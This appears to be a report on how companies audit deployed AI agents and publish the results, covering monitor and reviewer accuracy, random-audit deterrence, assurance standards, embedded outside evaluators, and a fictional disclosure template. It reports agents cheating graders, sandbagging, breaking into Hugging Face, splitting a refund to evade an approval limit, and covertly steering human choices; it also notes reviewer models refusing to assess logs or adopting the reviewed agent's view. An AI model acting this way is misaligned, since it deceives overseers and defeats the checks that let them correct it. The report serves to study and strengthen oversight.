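
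OpenAI's published account compares its system's alerts with cases that employees reported separately. Over five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents at work and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity, IT Brief UK reported. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, so the figure isn't a count of real misbehaviour. OpenAI said the system had flagged every case that employees reported. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. The comparison would be more informative if people had also read a random sample of the records, which would include cases that nobody had noticed.

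Pistillo and colleagues suggest that developers also test their human reviewers, by planting flawed proposals among those their agents put forward and publishing the share that staff reject. They cite an Anthropic trial in which participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. The agents were advising on research decisions, so the figure may not apply to someone checking refunds, but it is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer catches everything.

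### How well models and people judge transcripts

METR built its collection to test the models it had been using to review runs for cheating and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on 5% of clean runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best models caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the cheating but only around 80% of the sandbagging. Better models evidently helped more with cheating, which usually leaves traces in an agent's code, than with sandbagging, which may not show in the output. METR's reviewers did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's written reasoning. A company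 that doesn't log its agents' reasoning should expect its reviewers to miss more of the misbehavior that shows up only in that reasoning.

Both tests probably make the reviewers look more accurate than they are. METR found no natural examples of the most serious sandbagging, so it had to tell a model to sandbag and then edit those instructions out of the model's reasoning. METR says the resulting examples are often obvious. Even so, the reviewers sometimes missed obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, slowed the scoring program's clock by a factor of 1,000. The reviewer, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's legitimate improvements.

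A 5% false-alarm rate is also far higher than the 1% in the worked example, and would produce about 50,000 false flags in a million actions. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* reports weaker results than METR's. Dropping one of the audit's criteria would reduce the full audit's false-alarm rate to 7.4% and its catch rate to 61.7%. The corresponding figures for the gated audit are 4.4% and 63.0%.

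Hall and Thompson conclude that model reviewers are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for jobs that require catching nearly every case. Their conclusion about estimation holds only where violations are fairly common, because the estimate needs a correction that fails when violations are rare.

To make the correction, a company subtracts the false-alarm rate from the share of runs flagged, then divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. If a reviewer with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 10% of runs, the corrected estimate is 5/75, or 6.7%. In the million-action example, the model flags 1.0089% of actions. If the company knows that the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%, the correction gives the right answer of 100 violations. If the company believed the rate was 0.9%, it would estimate about 1,200.

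Transluce's figures for coding agents are close to this limit. Its judge, Claude Opus 5, found severe cases of weakened review in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset and of overstated success in 1.8%. If the judge wrongly called even 1% of clean sessions severe, about half of the reported cases would be false. To guard against this, Transluce rewrote the judge's instructions after checking severe verdicts by hand, and had a second model argue against each severe verdict. The judge had more trouble detecting omissions than actions, because it had to check the entire transcript to establish that an agent never ran a required review.

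Some models refuse to review agent logs. When Hall and Thompson used METR's original prompt, both Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to assess the logs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* reports refusals in its gated audit for 14 unsafe runs and one safe run, so the transcripts that most needed review were the most likely to go unreviewed. A company should count any action a model refuses to assess as unreviewed and have a person review it.

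A model reviewer can also adopt the point of view of the agent it is reviewing. Hall and Thompson note that METR's investigators found GPT-5.6 Sol often did this when reading transcripts. The investigators added that they had no protection against reviewers that deceived them. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model is more lenient toward models from the same company.

There is less evidence about human reviewers' errors, because researchers usually treat human labels as correct and score models against them. METR presumed that 8,229 runs nobody had reviewed were harmless. It expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it left the runs out of its accuracy figures. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, people were worse than models at noticing altered records.

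### When random audits deter

Audits may also change what agents do, if the agents expect them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this with an economic model, which nobody has yet tested in an experiment. In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into hiding the unauthorised one. It knows the odds of an audit and picks whatever its training objective scores highest.

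A violation loses the agent points on average if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the gain. Suppose a violation would gain the agent 10 points, the penalty is 2,000 points, and an audit detects the violation half the time even after the agent has tried to hide it. Auditing 1% of actions makes the expected penalty 0.01 × 0.5 × 2,000 = 10 points, which equals the gain, so any higher rate deters the agent. A person's limited wealth caps the penalty, but a developer writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty much higher, so rare audits could be enough.

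Gans and Holden show that rare random audits deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance which actions the developer will audit, and the developer must be able to impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If an agent can erase the evidence and still gain overall from the violation, no penalty or audit rate will deter every type. In the example, the chance of detection would fall from a half to zero, so the expected penalty would be zero however large the penalty was. The developer would then have to keep better evidence, make hiding it harder, or reduce the gain from a violation, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping.

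In the model, more frequent audits deter some agents but lead those who still violate the rules to hide their actions better, so audits may detect a smaller share of the remaining violations. A company that doubles its audits and finds fewer violations therefore can't tell from the count alone whether its agents are committing fewer violations or hiding more of them.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' message board dealt mainly with tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and an agent that gave up earned nothing. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could lose them only the credit for the task, so trying a break-in was never worse than stopping. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden attribute the failure to a penalty that was too small and a grader that was fixed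 in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

A deployer can use only part of this. The shop doesn't train its agent, and a threat written into the agent's instructions may not change what the agent does. But the shop can rely on the payment processor's records, which the agent can't edit. It can also draw its sample after the month has ended, so that neither the agent nor the staff who run it can know in advance which refunds someone will check.

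## Outside auditors, certificates and what they make public

When the shop's own staff draw the sample, read it and report the result, everyone else has to trust them. Suppose a shoe brand sells through the shop and pays for refunds on its shoes. The brand wants to know whether supervisors approve large refunds, but it can't see the shop's records. The shop could hire an auditor to check a statement about those refunds, or show the brand a certificate it already holds. The brand would learn very little about the refunds from most certificates.

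### How an assurance engagement works

In an assurance engagement, an independent practitioner checks a company's statement and writes a conclusion for others to rely on. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for engagements about anything other than past financial accounts. It allows a practitioner to accept the work only if the criteria are suitable, the people relying on the conclusion can read them, and the practitioner expects to be able to get the necessary evidence. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Our agent handles refunds responsibly" would fail as a criterion, because two practitioners could apply it and reach opposite conclusions. The practitioner must also be independent of the company, so they can't own its shares or charge a fee that depends on the result.

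Suppose the shop states that from January to June 2026, a supervisor approved at least 99% of refunds above €200 before the agent paid them. The practitioner would get the list of refunds from the payment processor, since the agent's log might omit some, then draw 300 at random and look for each one's approval in the approval system's records. If all 300 have one, the practitioner can be 95% confident that the share without approval is below 1%. If the sample included one unapproved refund, it would have to contain about 470 refunds to support the same conclusion. Practitioners routinely set a tolerable error like this before they start, but Zhao's three verdicts don't allow for one.

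ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to conclude that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the statement is wrong. A company can call either one "independent assurance" in a press release, but a brand can tell which it was from the wording of the conclusion.

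Evidence may also be missing, for instance because the approval system has deleted its older entries. The practitioner then has to qualify the conclusion or, if the gap is serious enough, decline to give one. This is close to Zhao's "undecidable", and the brand at least learns which months nobody could check.

### The design of a control and its working over a period

A control is a step that prevents or catches errors, such as a payment system blocking any payment over €200 that has not been approved. A report on a control's design covers a single date. The practitioner reads the rule, inspects the settings and judges whether the control would prevent or catch errors if it operated as described. A report on its operation covers a period, and the practitioner tests how the control worked in practice, usually on a sample.

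The brand needs both. When the agent split a blocked €480 refund into three payments of €160, a sample of refunds above €200 would have contained none of the three, so the control would have seemed to work perfectly. A practitioner examining the design might have noticed that the limit applied to each payment and not to each order. But a design report dated 1 January would not show whether supervisors started sharing a password in February, or whether someone later switched the rule off for a busy weekend.

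### What a company can buy

HubSpot, like many sellers of agent products, has a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service provider's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

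The processing integrity category matters most for refunds because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A report on security alone could find no problems even if the agent refunded the wrong people. Even when the report includes processing integrity, the auditor examines agent actions only where a control under test applies to them. If the shop lists supervisor approval among its controls, a Type 2 auditor will probably sample refunds and check for approvals, but otherwise the auditor may never open the refund log.

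A seller's SOC 2 report can also leave out the parts of an agent system that most need checking. The seller may exclude its own suppliers, including the company whose model runs the agent. The report may assume that customers operate certain controls. For example, if the seller lets customers switch off human approval, keeping it on is the customer's responsibility, and the seller's auditor gives no opinion on whether any customer did.

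The most useful part of a Type 2 report is the list of controls, tests and results. It might show that 2 of 25 sampled refunds had no approval, even though the auditor could still give a favourable opinion overall. Only customers, business partners, regulators and others who know the system well may read the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The public version, SOC 3, uses the same criteria and also covers a period, but it omits the tests and their results. Its readers would therefore see the auditor's favourable opinion but not learn about the missing approvals.

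An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews it uses to run its AI work. The standard's annex includes a control on recording event logs, but the auditor judges whether the organisation has a working process for making decisions such as what to log. An auditor might look at a few log entries as evidence that the process exists, but wouldn't use them to calculate how often the agent broke a rule. Certificates normally last three years, with a check each year. The public can see the certificate and its scope, and anyone can ask the certification body whether it is still valid, but the audit report belongs to the client.

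AIUC-1 comes closer to covering what agents do. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), has an insurance business. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, limits on the number or value of payments, and records of its tool calls. An independent tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its task.

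In that example, human approval is an optional, supplemental control, so the brand couldn't infer from an AIUC-1 certificate that a supervisor approves anything. The attack test is valuable because it involves the agent itself, not just the paperwork. But an agent that refuses every improper refund in a test could still have paid several in March. The tool-call records would help an auditor find those payments if the auditor checks the records against the policy rather than just confirming that they exist.

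AIUC argues that published case studies should include evidence of both how controls are designed and how they operate in the deployed system, and it lists activity logs as one possible form of evidence. It also wants companies to reassess an agent after a change to its model, instructions, tools or approval thresholds. Otherwise, an annual certificate can stop matching the agent in use before it expires, since a seller may replace the model twice in a year. This advice is sound, though AIUC has a commercial interest in it.

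| What the company buys | What the auditor examines | Does the auditor examine real agent actions? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Design of controls on one date | No | Nothing beyond the fact that the report exists |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Design and operation of controls over a period | Only where a tested control applies to them | The same; customers can usually read the report |
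| SOC 3 | As for SOC 2, Type 2 | As for SOC 2, Type 2 | A short report with the opinion but no test results |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A management system | At most a few, as evidence of a process | The certificate and its scope |
| AIUC-1 | An agent's controls, and its behaviour under test | Test actions, plus real records as evidence of logging | What the company chooses to show |
| Engagement on a specific claim | The claim, such as the one about refunds | Yes, if the claim is about actions | The conclusion, if the company publishes it |

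The company being examined normally pays for all of these. Companies also pay the auditors of their financial accounts, and professional rules limit the worst conflicts of interest. A subtler problem is that the client also chooses what the auditor examines. Without any wrongdoing by the auditor, the shop could pay for a SOC 2 report on the security of its website, receive a favourable opinion and display the logo beside a paragraph about its refund agent, which the report did not cover.

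The brand could avoid this by asking for the last kind of engagement in the table. It would cost the shop more than reusing an existing report, because the practitioner would have to agree on new criteria and learn how the agent's records work. For a shop with a few hundred large refunds a month, though, the sample is small.

### Outsiders inside AI developers

AI developers have started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators see the material and publish evidence and conclusions. Under an arrangement of 15 October 2026, six people from METR have employee-like access, which Anthropic compares to the access examiners have when they work inside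 a bank. They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (also reported in Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

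Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access, and has nothing to report without it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment it published in November, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks attributed this to fear of losing trade secrets. One measure under discussion was having company staff watch the evaluators work. Experts told Reuters they were also concerned that the companies choose their own reviewers.

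The November assessment shows how much a company can remove when it has the right to redact. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and might help its competitors move faster.

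That is hard to reconcile with the word "narrow". However, the pace of a developer's research is among its most commercially sensitive information, and METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Competitors should usually learn less from log entries about an agent's rule-breaking. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out, though not the details.

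### How a review can account for what it leaves out

METR had published a more complete account of its working conditions in May, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The review examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. An auditor of agents could copy the review's treatment of confidential material with few changes, although the review isn't an audit of agent actions.

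It lists the non-public material that METR received, including an internal review, the survey questions Anthropic asked its staff, and answers to more than two dozen earlier questions from METR. An appendix shows when METR shared its disagreements and drafts with Anthropic. It also states that Anthropic could redact sensitive information, that METR could reveal whether it had, and that Anthropic redacted nothing. It discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, because the process was still a pilot. METR wrote that it aimed to remove such vetoes in future, and Anthropic's October terms did so.

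A company's veto over publication is a problem even when it is disclosed, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and may not learn of any it blocked. In this case Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a failure to publish would at least have looked odd.

Access also let METR correct an error that no outside reader could have found. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model met a certain threshold. Five had at first given answers that suggested it might, and Anthropic had followed up with them. In correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had answers from only 15 of the 16. METR also objected that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", which would cover both a 1% risk and a 49% risk.

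Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as it had received it and one that anticipated the corrections. In the second, METR no longer had any issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR rightly recommended that readers use the original review, because the miscounted answer would have been much easier to miss if METR had released only the updated one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but its more important finding was that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use.

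This openness is limited, because METR did not review whether Anthropic was justified in keeping its supporting evidence out of the report. An auditor of the shop's agent should review whether the shop is justified in withholding evidence, since a company could label a log entry confidential only because it is embarrassing.

A pilot that METR ran earlier in 2026 came closest to an outside examination of working agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and approved which non-public information METR disclosed. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions. Any auditor could include a short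 statement like this. The pilot assessed how dangerous such agents might be, but it did not measure how often they broke company rules, which would have required a stated policy and a count of violations.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The subject and access differ by agreement.

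| Assessor | What it will assess | Agent records within the agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | In the first stage, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | None specified; it studies the models' internal workings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Samples of training and test runs, and monitoring records |
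| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but reads the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

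Transluce published its terms before starting work, which makes them easy to judge. Its staff, each of whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December. They will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can state publicly whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text of the report.

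For anyone interested in agents, the most important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A developer's staff are likely to get its newest models first, so the public may learn least about the agents with the most access to the company's systems.

Apollo Research's project at OpenAI looks most like an assurance engagement because it tests specific claims. Apollo's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and drew many of its ideas from auditing in other industries. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the OpenAI project, which puts six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims. One of these, that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", concerns what agents did at work, unlike the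 claims about training and tests.

By Zhao's rules, a single authenticated attempt at subversion would contradict that claim, but supporting it would require records of everything the agents did. The access OpenAI lists for the first stage includes behaviour its monitors flagged, but flagged cases alone don't show how many others the monitors missed. Apollo plans to cover internal use in its second report. If Apollo also receives a random sample of unflagged transcripts at that stage, the conclusion will be much stronger.

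The pilot has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. Financial auditors also ask managers for written statements, but don't accept them as a substitute for other evidence. In the pilot, OpenAI can keep an employee's account out of the report by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. It may also explain the effect of redactions, which OpenAI can't request merely because a finding is unfavourable.

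Goodfire's role is further from an audit, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz considers the role close to contract work and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in favour of its independence, but an auditor would still have to disclose that its client might buy it.

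OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of its monitors, along the lines of a proposal METR published on 14 October. OpenAI and METR had recently stress-tested the monitors. The new assessment may be the most useful of the projects for deployers, because an outsider's measurement of how many planted violations a monitor catches would help readers interpret later reports of "no severe alerts".

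Findings may take a while to become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for an error rate. A report should give the date the assessor first told the company about the problem.

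### Audits that developers must commission or have promised

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest makers of the most advanced AI models. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. A developer can be required to commission an audit without having to publish the auditor's report, so anyone relying on these audits will need to check what the statute requires developers to release, and with what redactions.

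The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary but will have an effect sooner. Its signatories "pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the Accord, according to Mowshowitz.

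The December deadline is for hiring an auditor, which a company can do without publishing anything. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner needs suitable criteria before accepting an engagement, so an auditor who signs in December will have to agree criteria with the client or wait for the standards. Criteria that the client helped to write deserve a close look.

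Google and Meta may have the most left to do, since neither said how many records it searched when it confirmed its agents' break-ins. But the Accord applies only to its signatories, and the Illinois law only to large developers. An outsider will check the shop's refunds only if the shop chooses to pay for it or the shoe brand requires it in their contract.

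## What a credible published account contains

A useful test for each of the eleven items below is whether, if it were left out, a company with worse practices could publish the same account. The items follow the order of an audit, because readers can't interpret a violation rate unless they know which actions it covers and how the company found the violations.

### The contents in order

1. The agents, actions and period covered. Otherwise a company with five agents could publish the results of the best one. The total number of actions belongs here, because later percentages depend on it.
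2. The policy and its version, preferably with the full text. Readers can then tell a strict rule from one that hardly any action could break, and see whether the company relaxed it since the last account.
3. The records that exist and who writes each one. Readers need to know which findings rest only on a log that the agent's own harness wrote.
4. How the company tested whether the records are complete. It should compare the agent's log with a second writer's record and give the number of actions missing from each.
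5. How many actions the company reviewed, how it chose them, and who did the choosing and reading. If the team that runs the agent picks the sample, it can avoid a bad week.
6. The reviewer's measured error rate, whether the reviewer is a person or an AI model. A reviewer who misses half the violations makes the agent look twice as reliable as it is.
7. The violations found, with a denominator for every figure and the time from violation to detection. A long delay means that the agent could have repeated the same mistake many times before anyone noticed.
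8. What the company changed as a result. Readers of the next account can then look for an effect.
9. Who outside the company checked the account, which parts they checked, and who paid them. "Independently reviewed" could otherwise refer to a security certificate.
10. Known gaps. Customers learn from these where they need to be careful themselves.
11. The publication date and the date of the next update. Readers can see whether the account is current, and a promised date makes it harder to skip a bad quarter quietly.

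### What existing templates leave out

The template closest to this list is the Auditability Card, which Nian and colleagues propose as a short disclosure for any agent system. Five of its six questions cover their five dimensions of auditability, from which actions the system records to what protects the record from changes. The sixth covers what happens when logs are missing or detached from the system that wrote them. In a partial card for their tool Aegis, they answer the sixth question by stating that Aegis has no built-in recovery and depends on external evidence, a limitation that sales material would rarely disclose.

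The Card describes the evidence a system can produce, so it has no place to report the period an audit covered, the sample it examined or the violations it found. But it takes little work to complete, and Nian and colleagues suggest that agent frameworks could fill in part of it automatically from their settings. That would give a company a start on describing its policy, records and known gaps.

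Zhao's worksheet for checking a claim adds some of what the Card lacks. It has fields for the four elements of an auditable claim, including the period, and for the result, the gaps and their next steps, and what cannot be settled from any record. In the worked example about March emails, one next step is to have the mail gateway check for a grant before delivering an email. Zhao advises companies to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim and to publish the Card beside it. The worksheet has no fields for a sample, the reviewer's errors, the time to detection or an outside checker.

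*AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, is a draft guide to what companies should disclose in their annual, sustainability and responsible-AI reports. Its four parts cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. It comes closer than the Card to covering reviews and results, because it prompts companies to explain how they conduct audits, who conducts them and how often, and it lists audit results and incident reports among possible metrics. But these prompts apply to the company as a whole. A company could follow them all without giving the number of actions its agents took, a denominator for its violations or its reviewers' error rate.

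Under the draft, companies should also disclose only material information, meaning information that could influence the decisions of a report's main readers. A thousand misdirected emails might be immaterial to a bank's investors, but they would matter a great deal to the affected customers. According to a table in the draft, business clients make limited use of financial filings and rely mainly on incident reports and documents that describe a particular model or system. A company should therefore publish its account of how it audits its agents as a separate document and link to it from the annual report.

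*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more detailed templates. It covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practices for systems less mature. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a filter that checks the model's output, as well as an agent's tools, permissions and approval steps.

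The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had objected to the same exclusion in an earlier outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that researchers had already produced several frameworks for documenting systems. The objection is especially strong for agents, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can cost a company money once it is connected to a payment system.

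In NIST's model template, the only compulsory field is the one that identifies the model, and the field for monitoring after release is optional. The guidance on dates is more useful for an agent account. If a company adds monitoring results after release, Amironesei and Dunietz want the document to show when it was last updated. They also note that readers need to know what period the results cover. They allow anyone to write a "profile" that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. An industry group could write one for agent audits, but it would fit awkwardly because thousands of companies may use the same model under different policies.

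Auditability is also one of ten principles in the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define it as keeping an agent's decisions and actions "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". Under this principle, developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and deployers should protect the logs and set up alerts. The principle doesn't call for publication, so a company could meet it without telling the public how often its agents broke a rule.

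Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI proposal to give each user a ledger of what the agent did on their behalf. These ledgers could improve a published account, because users know what they asked for and may recognise mistakes that a reviewer would miss. A company could report how many users opened their ledger and how many found an error.

None of these templates has a place for the reviewer's error rate, so a company could fill in all of them and readers still couldn't interpret a low violation count.

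### What a company may hold back

A company has good reasons to withhold its detection rules, personal data and customers' secrets. Someone who knows exactly what triggers an alert can avoid setting it off. But the company doesn't need to hide the size of a random sample, because knowing that it reads one action in a hundred doesn't reveal which one. Readers rarely need names or message contents, since counts are usually enough. Very small counts can identify people, though, so a company may have to combine "one complaint from a wheelchair user in Malta" with a larger category.

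A company could misuse any of these reasons to hide an embarrassing result. The European Union has already had to deal with this problem under its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. They must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it and must also publish their response to the auditor's recommendations.

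The platforms may remove information from the public version if it is confidential or if publishing it would endanger security or harm users. A platform that does this must send regulators the complete report and its reasons for the removal, according to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. In its guidance, the European Commission accepts redactions only as an exception and wants platforms to mark each one visibly, for example with blacked-out text. It objects to "silent redactions" because the public can't tell whether anything is missing.

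Under the same guidance, information counts as confidential only if few people know it, its disclosure would cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. A platform must show this for specific passages rather than claim that a whole report is confidential, and the Commission rejects generic claims. The platform may paraphrase a qualifying passage only if that is absolutely necessary.

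The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to describe the "character and justification" of any redaction in the documents it makes them publish, as far as they can without defeating the redaction's purpose. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so a later investigator can compare the two versions. Other companies could easily keep their unredacted text too.

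A company that deploys agents usually has no regulator to receive the complete account, but it can show it to an outsider. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials. METR judged the redactions by their scope, Anthropic's public reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and society's, and whether they were material. An auditor of agents could give an opinion on the same four points in a paragraph.

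An outside assessor should also disclose the concessions it made to the company. In its report on four AI developers, METR says it offered the companies a "silent exit option" and contested redactions only above a relatively high bar. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn.

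Outsiders can also test detection rules that the public never sees. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and METR reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. A company could publish how many planted violations its monitor missed in a test like this without revealing how the monitor works.

The totals should include withheld cases. If a company found 18 violations and describes only 15, it should state that it found 18 and explain why it withheld the details of the other three.

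### A fictional account and a vague statement

Suppose a travel company uses an agent to email customers, change bookings and pay refunds. Its account for the third quarter of 2026, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents and actions | Our booking agent, 1 July to 30 September 2026. It took 400,000 external actions through our mail, reservation and payment systems: 310,000 emails, 72,000 booking changes and 18,000 refunds. The seller replaced its model on 17 August. |
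| 2. Policy | Policy A-3, version 5 (full text attached). Rule 1: no email contains another customer's personal details. Rule 2: the agent changes a booking or pays a refund only at the customer's request. Rule 3: a supervisor approves any refund above a set amount before payment. |
| 3. Records | The agent's harness writes the agent log. Our mail gateway, an outside reservation system and our payment processor keep their own records. A separate system records supervisors' approvals. |
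| 4. Completeness | The gateway, reservation system and processor recorded 400,000 actions. The agent log contains 399,640 of them (99.91%) and no others. A logging fault on 9 August explains 345 of the 360 missing entries. We can't explain the other 15. |
| 5. Review | After each month ended, our internal audit team drew actions at random from the three outside-the-log records, 4,000 in all. Compliance staff who do not run the agent checked them against rules 1 and 2. A program checked all 2,400 refunds above the set amount against rule 3. |
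| 6. Reviewer's error rate | Internal audit hid 200 invented violations of rules 1 and 2 in the sample. After a second person had checked every flag, the review had caught 170 (85%). |
| 7. Violations | Rules 1 and 2: 12 in 4,000 actions (0.3%), with a median of 23 days to detection. Rule 3: 6 in 2,400 refunds (0.25%), each detected the next morning. Customers reported 23 other violations, all of rule 1. Supervisors refused 130 of the 2,524 refund requests they received. |
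| 8. Changes | Since 14 September, the gateway has held emails that contain another customer's booking number. Since 21 September, the processor has rejected large refunds without an approval number. |
| 9. Outside check | An accounting firm, which we paid, repeated the refund check and reread 400 of the sampled actions. It gave limited assurance on items 4 to 7 (report attached). |
| 10. Gaps and withheld information | The agent also submitted about 2,100 forms on hotel websites. Only the harness records these, so we left them out. We withhold the refund limit, because people could claim just below it, and the gateway's exact rule. The accounting firm saw both. |
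| 11. Dates | Published 23 November 2026. The next account, for October to December, will appear on 22 February 2027. |

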